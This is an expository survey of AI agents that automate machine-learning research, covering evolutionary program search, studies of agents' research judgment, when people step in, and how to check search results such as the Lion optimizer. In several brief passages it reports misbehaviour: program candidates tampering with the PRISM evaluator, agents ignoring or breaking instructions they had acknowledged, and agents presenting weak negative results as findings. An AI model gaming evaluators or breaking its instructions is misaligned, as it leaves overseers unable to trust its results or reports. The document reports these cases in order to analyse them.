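$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1 + s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}}$$

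where $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best candidate scores before and after the strategy's turn, and $W$ is the number of candidates tested in it. The logarithm gives more credit for progress from a high starting score, since that is usually harder. A gain of 0.1 counts about 31% more from 0.7 than from 0.5.

On the noise-filter task that EvoTrias also used, EvoX began by choosing earlier programs at random. When progress stalled, it refined the single best program, which didn't help. It then combined programs with different strengths, such as smoothness and quick response, which gave the largest gain. Later it switched to bolder redesigns and finally to small adjustments. The result scored 34.1% higher than a search that kept the random strategy throughout. Across eight mathematical and six computer-systems problems, EvoX matched or beat three rival open systems in most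 comparisons.

Some of these scores may be unreliable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that the usual evaluator for the noise filter could give an over-smoothed signal a higher score than the true signal. On PRISM, a task of placing models on chips, Liu and colleagues report a score of 30.52, against 21.89 for the best human design. But Farahbakhsh and colleagues give 26.26 as the known optimum and found that candidates could tamper with PRISM's evaluator. Unless the two studies set the task up differently, the score of 30.52 is probably not genuine.

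AlgoEvo's main gain was in efficiency. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, it tested about 39 candidates while its rivals tested 500. Its routes on new maps averaged 7.007 in length, compared with 7.337 for the best rival and 7.990 for always going to the nearest city. Across six tasks, it was best on ten of twelve quality measures.

In that task, AlgoEvo could edit only the function that picks the next city. The surrounding code, which built the route, was fixed. This limited where changes could go more than what they could do, because the function received the distances between all the cities. In principle, it could plan an entire route internally and return only the next stop. To rule out such a method, a person has to restrict the function's inputs or running time.

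AgentDiscover outperformed its rivals at speeding up a program for a simulated processor. Its program ran in 1,016 cycles after $25 of model use, while the best rival's took 1,098 cycles after $118. AgentDiscover's programs would also have won seven past programming contests against the original human entrants. When the agent stalled, it could end its session, and a new agent took over with an empty context but the same database, tools and notes. Improvements often followed these restarts.

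Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison of 30 fixed search strategies in which none reliably beat a simple baseline, much as Li and Talwalkar had found for architectures. This comparison supports their case for letting the agent choose the strategy. However, most of their results come from single runs, and they haven't analysed which strategies the agent used. The controlled test with EvoTrias also casts doubt on their case, because a fixed program directed the search better than an agent did.

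### Choosing where to begin

A starting program brings its designer's assumptions into the search. Gan and colleagues measured the effect by running RecRSI from four existing recommendation algorithms on four data sets. They scored each algorithm by how high it ranked the items people had chosen. On data about CDs, starting from SASRec raised the score from 0.349 to 0.433. Starting from MoRec, which scored higher at first, raised it only from 0.380 to 0.415. Starting from NGCF also improved the score, but only to 0.337, which was below SASRec's score before any search. NGCF's final score was below SASRec's starting score on the other three data sets too. Each search had at most 12 full tests, so a longer one might have overcome a poor start.

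*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design cache replacement policies, the rules that decide what to discard when a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, is full. AlphaEvolve could have rewritten any file in the simulator, but the researchers restricted it to the replacement policy. They tried starting from simple policies, then settled on Mockingjay, the best published policy, because a single simulation could take more than 12 hours and a strong start saved time. After 18 days, the search had improved on Mockingjay by 0.9% on a standard set of programs.

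In Gupta and colleagues' search for a better cache replacement policy, permission to delete the starting design mattered more than its quality. They started from Mockingjay, which was 9.5% slower on recorded workloads from Google's servers than the basic rule of discarding whatever has gone unused longest. One run kept Mockingjay's core and produced a policy 5.4% faster than the basic rule. Another removed Mockingjay's main components and produced a policy 8.2% faster than the basic rule, which was 5.3% better than the best earlier policy for these workloads.

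The instructions included the policy's storage limit of 48 kilobytes, but the models occasionally ignored instructions. A program could count lines of code and reject candidates that were too long, but it couldn't easily work out how much storage a design would need in real hardware, so people checked that by hand.

A language model can also draft the search space. In RecRSI, one model reads the starting code and lists possible changes, such as a new way of scoring items or a new training goal, with rules for combining them. A second model looks for gaps, duplicates and changes that would have no effect. In one case it rejected a component because training would never have used its new settings. The system found better algorithms than its strongest rival in most comparisons, by an average of 2.6% on the main measure. Researchers still decided which parts of the code the models could change,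 which limits any search space the models can draft.

### Signs that the space needs changing

A space may be too narrow if the search stalls and the best candidates all look alike. When Liu and colleagues kept the random strategy for the noise filter, the score rose from 0.499 to 0.530 and then stopped, and nearly every program was a simple moving average. The search space included more complex filters, so the strategy was the cause. If several different strategies stall at the same kind of program, the space is the more likely cause. Another sign of a narrow space is a best candidate at the edge of the permitted range. If the best learning-rate schedules had all used the highest base rate allowed, 0.1, the researchers would have had reason to raise the limit. But systems can also reach the same top score because no better one exists. On PRISM, five systems tied at 26.26, the known optimum.

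When the search space is too wide, most candidates fail to run or score no better than chance, and long searches make little progress. A designer can then remove operations, start from a working program, or use knowledge of the problem to add a restriction, as the FunSearch team did when it limited the search to symmetrical solutions. Candidates that score well but break an unstated rule also show that the space is too wide, because it includes solutions nobody would accept.

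Running random search on the same budget tests whether the space already contains the answer. If random search does about as well as the elaborate method, most of the credit belongs to whoever designed the space or to the model that writes the candidates. With Gemini 3 Pro as the proposer, Liu and colleagues found that random selection of earlier programs was enough for large gains on Cloudcast, a task about moving data cheaply between cloud regions. The instructions can also contain the answer. The cache policy that abandoned Mockingjay ended up close to SHiP, an older human design that was among the policies Gupta and colleagues had drawn on for their prompts.

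## Deciding what to try, when to step in and when to stop

Even with a sound test, good data and a sensible search space, a project can spend its whole budget on the wrong idea. Suppose the company that wants a better model for questions about contracts gives a research agent six days and $3,000. Someone has to decide whether to improve the model's handling of long documents or its legal knowledge, and which of twenty possible experiments to pay for. Later, someone has to decide when to correct the agent and when to abandon an approach that isn't working. Researchers call skill at these decisions research judgment, or research taste.

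### What the laboratories have handed over

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, divides AI research into six phases: decide what to work on and where to put resources, design ideas and specifications, build code and datasets, run training and tests, analyse the results, and communicate them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used this scheme to classify the output of its researchers' coding agents. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

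These shares measure the volume of text, which is a poor guide to who decides. Deciding to drop a project may take one sentence, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. But OpenAI also states that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites an early 2026 risk assessment of four leading laboratories, which found no sign that agents were choosing research priorities or controlling budgets at any of them.

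People also step in while agents work. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. But over the previous six months, people had to correct, redirect or take over from agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI agent classified which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the unclear cases.

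The figure doesn't show how much each intervention mattered. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent system for materials science, sorts interventions by their role. A person may correct a software setting, supply a missing fact, rule out a method, settle a conflict that the system can't resolve, change the goal or stop the project. Correcting a setting saves an agent some time, but changing the goal may determine whether the project is worth anything.

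People need to correct AI systems less often than before, at least on single tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, all of which people had chosen, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model counted a task as a success if Claude had clearly completed it without needing correction.

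### Choosing the question

An agent can choose a research question if people let it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly thought of a question, studied it and wrote a paper, with no research input from people. AI reviewers considered the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. The one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced, so people had a large influence even with short instructions.

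*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by agents with the papers that people in the same fields went on to publish in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the directions a field was taking than at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. But the comparison rewards agreement with what people did, so a good idea that no researcher had would count against an agent.

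Kanke tested judgment more directly by running every experiment the agents proposed, including those they ranked last. In October 2026, six recent models each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. One of the 84 resulting sets failed, leaving 415 experiments. Before any experiment ran, the agents ranked the five in each set and estimated the chance that each would pass a threshold they had chosen. Separate agents then carried out the experiments, and three models audited the results.

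Two of the three auditing models had also searched the literature for similar earlier work. By these ratings, 194 of the 415 experiments were sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers wouldn't have thought of. For one paper, all eight sets from the four larger models began with the same experiment. Teams cost $23.93 per set and single agents cost $15.31, but teams showed no clear overall improvement.

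The agents were less good at ranking their ideas. Their top-ranked experiment matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first would have worked about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them highest.

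For the forecasts, Kanke used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the experiment passed its threshold and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, while a forecast based only on how often experiments passed for the other papers scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well as the agent that had designed them, so the agents' own reading and searching had not measurably improved their forecasts.

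All these ratings came from models, and two of the three auditors were among the models tested. No people did the task for comparison. Kanke also points out that the rankings didn't decide what ran, so the agents may have put less thought into them than they would with a real budget. The results support using agents to generate proposals but give little reason to trust agents to pick the best one.

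### Choosing which idea gets the compute

Ranking is easier when a fixed score defines success. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, worked with an agent that could write candidates much faster than it could test them. At each step the agent wrote 15 versions of the next candidate. A language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and only the winner was run. The model also saw earlier candidates and their scores. Foster and colleagues used comparisons because they found models unreliable at predicting exact results.

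On 20 machine-learning tasks, each with 24 hours on one chip, this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result. Letting the selecting model run small pilot experiments first raised it to 0.729. If the agent could have tested all 15 versions without using any of its 24 hours, and kept the best each time, it would have reached 0.748. Selection with pilots captured about 70% of that possible gain. Both methods needed roughly 15 hours to match what the original agent achieved in 24.

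Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with people on the same kind of decision. They set eight new problems in AI development and recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each problem. The expert or model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so differences in coding skill mattered less. Each attempt had 40 hours on one chip. They measured taste by how much computing it saved:

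$$M = \frac{\text{compute the expert needed}}{\text{compute the model needed}}$$

Both amounts are those needed to reach the worse of the two final scores. If the expert's best result took 40 hours and the model matched it in 20, then $M$ is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had an average $M$ of 2.3 against the best expert on each problem, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, $M$ for the leading models had doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results had doubled about every 15 months.

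The experts were still better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at one thing, accounting for random variation. The strongest ones first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment and rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

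Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so their test doesn't measure the ability to find a problem worth solving. On four of the tasks, they also tested two models without the scoring rule or the validation data, so the models had to work out how to measure progress themselves. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained an invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. For the contract company, these results suggest letting a current model choose experiments once the goal and the score are fixed, but they provide little evidence about whether the model should choose the goal.

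### Testing the next step

In open-ended work, research judgment often means deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models do this, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour that later proved unhelpful. Various Claude models suggested a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

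Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researchers' choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic also reports a check on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, in which the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Neither result alone shows whether the model has better judgment than a researcher. When somebody has just made a poor choice, most sensible alternatives will look better, and the same researcher might well choose differently if asked again. When the choice was strong, there is little room to beat it. What matters is how often each kind of moment occurs. If researchers go astray at a share $q$ of such moments, and every other moment is a strong one, the model's suggestion would win at a rate of

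$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1 - q)$$

At $q = 0.1$ this is 24%. It reaches 50% only when $q$ is about 0.68, so researchers would do better by always following the model only if they were going astray more than about two-thirds of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the 20% covers several models and many moments fall between the two extremes. The judge also knew that the researcher's detour had failed, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion.

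The test is better evidence of progress because the newer and older models were given the same 129 moments. It also suggests that a researcher who is stuck has good reason to ask a model for a second opinion, while one whose work is going well would usually do worse by switching to the model's suggestion.

### Six days without a supervisor

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues let agents make all these decisions for days at a time (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent tried to answer each question without access to the findings, and researchers who had written the original paper graded its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent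 works on the same question as a real study.

One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resembled what it was prepared for. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 for model use, separate credits for chips, access to the open web, and six days, including a one-day extension. The researchers also fixed a software fault and asked for a more readable final draft, but gave no advice on the research.

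The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the paper on TabPFN scored 1, a "Strong Reject". The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The graders also thought the agents' early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own. The trouble began when those hypotheses failed. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures in the logs:

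1. Poor judgment of what good research requires. The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as findings.
2. Uncreative responses to problems. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
3. Failure to backtrack. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it never tried a fundamentally new one, and instead argued that no such detector could exist.
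4. Poor use of resources. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
5. Instruction drift. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, then broke them. Both papers were too long for the conference to consider.

The third failure is the most relevant to deciding when to stop. The agents abandoned individual ideas too soon, after weak tests, and then persisted too long with the project that remained. They could have restarted with a fresh copy of the model that had no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but a person still had to conclude that the work needed a new approach. Because both papers were poor, the study can't show whether that reviewer would have recognised a good one.

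To check whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It did find a real dataset whose contents had shifted, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution.

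Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. They had also had far longer than the agents' six days. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers released the reviews and logs, except detailed records of the study whose original paper was still private.

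Newer models may do better. In the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, Opus 4.8 was slightly less efficient than the best experts ($M$ of 0.84), and Opus 5.5 was much more efficient than them. But those tests supplied a problem and a score, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations struggled mainly because they had no score to follow.

### Guided and unguided agents

If agents fail at a few important decisions, advice at those points should help more than constant supervision. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoResearchClaw* with an agent system that takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten topics with seven schedules of expert advice. In the table, a paper counts as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

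| When advice came | Valid papers, out of 10 | Mean score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Six key decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Before the experiments only | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| After the experiments only | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

The six key decisions were which literature to use, which hypotheses to test, how to design the experiments, how to read the results, what to claim in the draft, and whether the paper was good enough. Early advice made the experiments feasible; on one topic, it cut a plan from 240 combinations of settings to 60. Late advice kept the claims in line with the results, but it couldn't supply evidence the experiments hadn't produced.

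For one topic, the system had to compare eight ways of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. Without advice, it got identical results for all eight and still wrote a paper. Its automatic check passed the numbers because they had come from the experiment. With advice, the system had to confirm that the methods gave different results before going on, and the paper's score rose from 4 to 8.

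The advice came from scripts prepared in advance, so the study doesn't show how well people would spot these problems during a run. Each schedule also had only one run per topic, and the paper gives conflicting counts of the interventions. It is unclear why advice at every stage did worse than advice at six stages. Liu and colleagues suggest that the many extra approvals added noise, but luck may explain part of the difference.

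Smaller comparisons also suggest that guidance helps most when an agent is stuck. In *PaperClaw* (2026), a guided paper and an unguided one both scored 7 out of 10, while another unguided attempt that stalled before producing results scored 3. The papers were on different topics, so the comparison is only suggestive. In *RSI-Master* (2026), an agent was trying to improve a model at competition mathematics, and the model's score had stalled at 23.33%. An expert read the results so far and proposed a new strategy, and the score rose to 26.67% within 1.65 hours. A copy of the run without this advice stayed at 23.33% for the rest of its 12 hours. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain was equivalent to solving one more.

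Agents usually get stuck by making small adjustments when they need a different approach. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) reports this in three agents working on a search tool for telecom support tickets, and says that agents often need "babysitting" to deal with practical problems. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a long search for better network designs. When progress levelled off, the researchers changed the agent's brief to favour new structures over further tuning, but didn't tell it which structures to try.

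### The case for leaving an agent alone

People can also interrupt good work. *Pando* (2026) describes an agent that developed methods for working out how a model makes its decisions. The agent received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours, none of which pointed it towards any of its nine breakthroughs. The researchers encouraged it to try one technique it had considered and set aside, and the test confirmed that the technique didn't help. The most useful input was a general push to "try radical approaches" after almost four hours of small changes, and the agent thought of the successful approach itself.

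Other human inputs in that project were clearly worthwhile. People restarted the agent after interruptions, made its experiments run five times faster, and stopped it from breaking a rule of the task. These inputs left the choice of ideas to the agent.

A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent has gone off course, $r$ the chance that a person then puts it right, and $w$ the chance that a person diverts an agent that was doing well. If either kind of mistake wastes $L$ dollars and the check costs $c$, the expected gain is

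$$L\,[\,p\,r - (1 - p)\,w\,] - c$$

Suppose $L$ is $1,000, $c$ is $50, $r$ is 0.6 and $w$ is 0.1. If the agent is making steady progress and $p$ is 0.05, the check loses $115 on average. If the agent has stalled and $p$ is 0.5, the check gains $200 on average. At these values, checking pays when $p$ is above about 0.21. As agents improve, $p$ falls and people should step in less often. But when a mistake is expensive enough, a check can pay even if $p$ is low, as long as the person is more likely to fix a problem than to cause one.

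### Where to put the checkpoints

A practical rule is to have a person review the work before the agent commits a large share of the budget or closes off a line of work, and whenever progress stalls. Otherwise, the agent should work undisturbed. For the contract company, that means two fixed checkpoints and a few automatic alarms.

The first checkpoint comes before the main experiments. The company confirms the question, the data and what would count as a fair test of each idea, including how large a difference must be to stand out from ordinary variation between runs. It also writes down what result would end each line of work. The second checkpoint comes after the experiments and before the agent writes its conclusions. Someone checks whether the results can answer the question, which would have caught the eight identical results.

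The alarms should depend on things a program can measure, because the agents in the shadow evaluations judged their own progress poorly. The program could alert a person when the agent has spent a fifth of the budget without a gain larger than the variation between runs, when it is about to drop its main hypothesis, when an AI reviewer raises the same serious objection twice, or when the agent stops with much of its budget unspent. The program should also track money and time itself, and repeat the rules that the agent is likely to forget.

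When an alarm goes off, the person should first check whether the failed idea was tested fairly. If it was, a good next step is to ask for a different kind of approach without prescribing one, or to give the question to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the failed attempts. The company can adjust the checkpoints from experience, as a feature of AutoResearchClaw does by pausing more often at stages where people frequently overrule the system and less often where they nearly always approve. The checkpoint on the question should remain even if the company always approves, because the company is paying for the answer and has to decide what it wants to know.

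## Interpreting what the search found

At the end of a search, the company with the contract model has a winning program, its score, and perhaps a report by the agent that did the work. Someone still has to find out whether the gain is real, what caused it, and where else it will hold. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve did this largely by looking at charts and pictures. More systematic checks also exist, and they are needed because the winner's score is usually too high.

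### The best of a thousand

Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates that are all equally good, so that each would answer 90% of all possible questions about contracts correctly. The company scores each one on its own random sample of 1,000 questions, which gives every score a standard error of 0.95 points. The search keeps the highest. If the luck follows a bell curve, the highest of $N$ scores is on average

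$$\mu + c_N \times \mathrm{SE}$$

where $\mu$ is the true accuracy and $c_N$ depends only on the number of candidates. It is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. The best of the 1,000 will therefore score about 93%, and the company will see a gain of three points where there is none.

An ordinary significance test would not detect this. A single candidate scores at least 3.2 standard errors above its true accuracy only about once in 1,500 tries, but the search made 1,000 tries, so one such score would not be surprising.

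If the company scores every candidate on the same questions, and any two candidates disagree on 2% of them, the winner's lead from luck alone falls to about one point.

Real candidates do differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, though by less than it seems. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies. The share of the winner's lead that is real is, on average,

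$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}$$

If $\tau$ is 0.5 points and the candidates are scored on separate samples, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would appear to lead the average by 3.5 points, of which about 0.75 would be real. The candidate that is truly best would lead by about 1.6 points, so the search would probably have missed it.

### Six checks, roughly from cheap to expensive

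The company should first score the winner on held-out data. If its lead was luck, its score will fall back to about 90% on the new questions. This check works only once, because if the company scores its top 20 candidates on the held-out questions and keeps the best, it has run a second, smaller search. If those 20 are equally good, the winner's score will again be too high, by almost two points.

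Testing on fresh questions doesn't remove the luck in training, so the next check is to train the winner and the existing model several times each, with different random seeds. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a half-point gain is less than one standard error when each recipe is run once, and about two when each is run five times. The company should fix the number of runs in advance and include every run in the comparison.

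In 2026 the research organisation METR had six models try to speed up the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The models started from a record that people had already optimised heavily, and could spend up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

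The third check, ablation, removes one part of the winning recipe at a time. Say the recipe has a new learning-rate schedule, a different order of examples and an extra layer, and gains 1.2 points. If the gain falls to 0.1 without the schedule and stays at 1.2 without the layer, the company should keep the schedule and drop the layer. Ablation can mislead when two parts do the same job, since removing either changes nothing but removing both loses the gain. Removing parts in pairs reveals this but takes more runs.

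The measured gain also depends on what the company compares the new recipe with. The search has in effect tuned the winner thousands of times, so the company should tune the old recipe thoroughly too and hold both to the same standard of proof. When Prime Intellect set agents to work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps, the baseline had an accepted record of 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's stricter verification. A candidate measured by the looser standard could have appeared to save 40 steps against the 3,290 figure without being any better than the baseline.

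The last two checks are to test the result on a larger model and on a different task. Both take a lot of compute, and many results fail them. The data filters in the AutoData study lost their small advantage at 1.3 billion parameters. An earlier automated search found two optimizers, PowerSign and AddSign, but they did worse than the standard hand-designed optimizer when a later team used them to train image models.

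### How people simplified Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes how that later team evolved its own optimizer, Lion, and then worked out what it did. The search began with AdamW, the standard optimizer for large models, and made random changes to programs built from 45 mathematical functions. Each program trained a small network, which took at most 20 minutes on one chip. The models the team ultimately cared about could take more than 10,000 times as much computing to train.

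Higher scores on the small task did not always mean better results on larger ones. Chen and colleagues tracked each search's best programs on a task about 500 times larger than the one used for scoring. In one search, results on the larger task began to get worse after about 15% of the run, although the score on the small task kept rising. In another, the decline began at about 90%, and that search produced better programs. The decline came early in about half of 50 searches. The team therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the scoring task, then on one 100 times larger, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline.

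By the end of a search, around 70% of the statements in a typical program had no effect on its output. Software removed these automatically. The core of what remained of the chosen program was

$$m = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v, \qquad v' = -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m, \qquad \text{update} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2}}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives whether the error rises or falls, and how steeply, as one of the network's internal numbers increases. The program stored $v$ between steps and replaced it with $v'$. It also clipped the gradient, took its arcsine, and calculated a hyperbolic cosine.

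People did the rest. The hyperbolic cosine went because the program overwrote it before using it. They deleted the clipping and the arcsine and saw no loss of quality. The division gives 1 when $m$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, so it only extracts the sign. That left the odd pair of averages, one of them with a negative weight. With the constants rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, putting the first equation into the second gives

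$$v' = -0.1\,g + 1.1\,(0.1\,g + 0.9\,v) = 0.01\,g + 0.99\,v$$

which is an ordinary running average of past gradients. The exact constants would give a weight of 0.997 on the past instead of 0.99, so rounding changed the rule a little. The published Lion is partly a human revision, and it was this version that had to pass the later tests:

$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t$$

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,w_{t-1}\big)$$

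$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

In this final form, $w$ is one of the network's internal numbers, $m$ is the running average, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ gently pulls $w$ towards zero. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the new gradient is −2. Then $c_t$ is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, and $w$ goes down by $\eta$ (ignoring the pull towards zero), even though the new gradient alone would have raised it. It would go down by the same amount if $c_t$ were 25.

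Lion needs a lower learning rate than AdamW because its rule changes every internal number by the full learning rate at each step, while AdamW's steps are usually smaller. Chen and colleagues used a rate about a tenth as large in the three examples they list. Lion also stores one running record for each number, while AdamW stores two. An image model that needed 16 chips with AdamW fitted on eight with Lion.

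It is harder to say why Lion trains better models. Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. In one comparison, a network trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW but was about two percentage points more accurate on new images. The advantage shrank when the training images were heavily distorted, which makes sense if distortion also keeps the network from fitting them too closely. These observations fit the explanation but don't exclude others.

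The case for using two different averages, the strangest part of the evolved program, is firmer because Chen and colleagues also tested the rule with only one. An image model trained that way reached 78.2% accuracy whether the weight on the past was 0.9 or 0.99. It reached 79.5% with the full rule and 78.9% with AdamW, so in this test the rule needed both averages to beat AdamW.

The researchers also gave the baselines a fair chance by tuning the learning rate and weight decay for every optimizer. During the search, they tuned AdamW's constants with four times the compute of an evolutionary run, and evolution still did clearly better.

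Lion's advantage varies widely by task. It was 2.0 points on one image Transformer and 0.1 on an older type of image network. Language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on a very large body of text, predicted text equally well with or without Lion, though those trained with Lion did somewhat better on a range of language tests. Google deployed Lion in a search advertising model. A survey of optimizers, *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), praises Lion's readable rule but warns that discovered optimizers need especially careful validation across model sizes.

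### A rule without lines to read

DiscoRL is harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a rule converts an agent's experience into changes in its behaviour. Most hand-written rules rely on a forecast of future reward, called a value function. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues let a program learn the whole rule, including what the agent should predict. The program found an alternative to value functions. Although it learned the rule only from toy problems, the rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games.

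*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) extended this to a much larger scale with DiscoRL. Many agents learned in parallel under one shared rule, which the system adjusted to make them learn better. One version took about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or roughly 34 billion in total, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller follow-up. The later Disco103 rule matched or beat human-designed rules on Atari and two other sets of games, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026).

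DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, so it has no redundant statements to delete and no constants to round. Researchers can study it only from outside, by comparing the predictions its agents make with what happens next in the game. Nobody assigned these predictions a meaning, but Oh and colleagues found that they carry information about what will happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent will be about its next action. This gives people some idea of what information the rule uses, but not a formula they could check by hand or use to predict where the rule will fail.

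One such setting might be a game in which two agents cooperate, because each agent's learning changes the situation the other is learning from. An engineer could at least reason about how Lion would behave in a new setting from three equations, but researchers have to run an experiment to find out how Disco103 would. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* runs one that compares Disco103 with a hand-written rule.

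People can sometimes turn a learned rule into a formula they can read. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, researchers had a program learn only one component of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, within a framework whose mathematics they already understood. They studied what the learned component did and wrote a formula with the same main features. The resulting algorithm matched the best existing ones on simulated robots. The narrow search space made the component easier to interpret but ruled out more unusual rules.

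### Agents as reporters of their own results

When a research agent runs the search, it usually also writes the first interpretation of the results. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI tested how far people can rely on this interpretation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task called InnovationEval, in which an agent must invent a new way to train a language model after pretraining. The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 attempted the task without having seen the SDPO paper. Each had a strong baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access.

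Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training times and left out the gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

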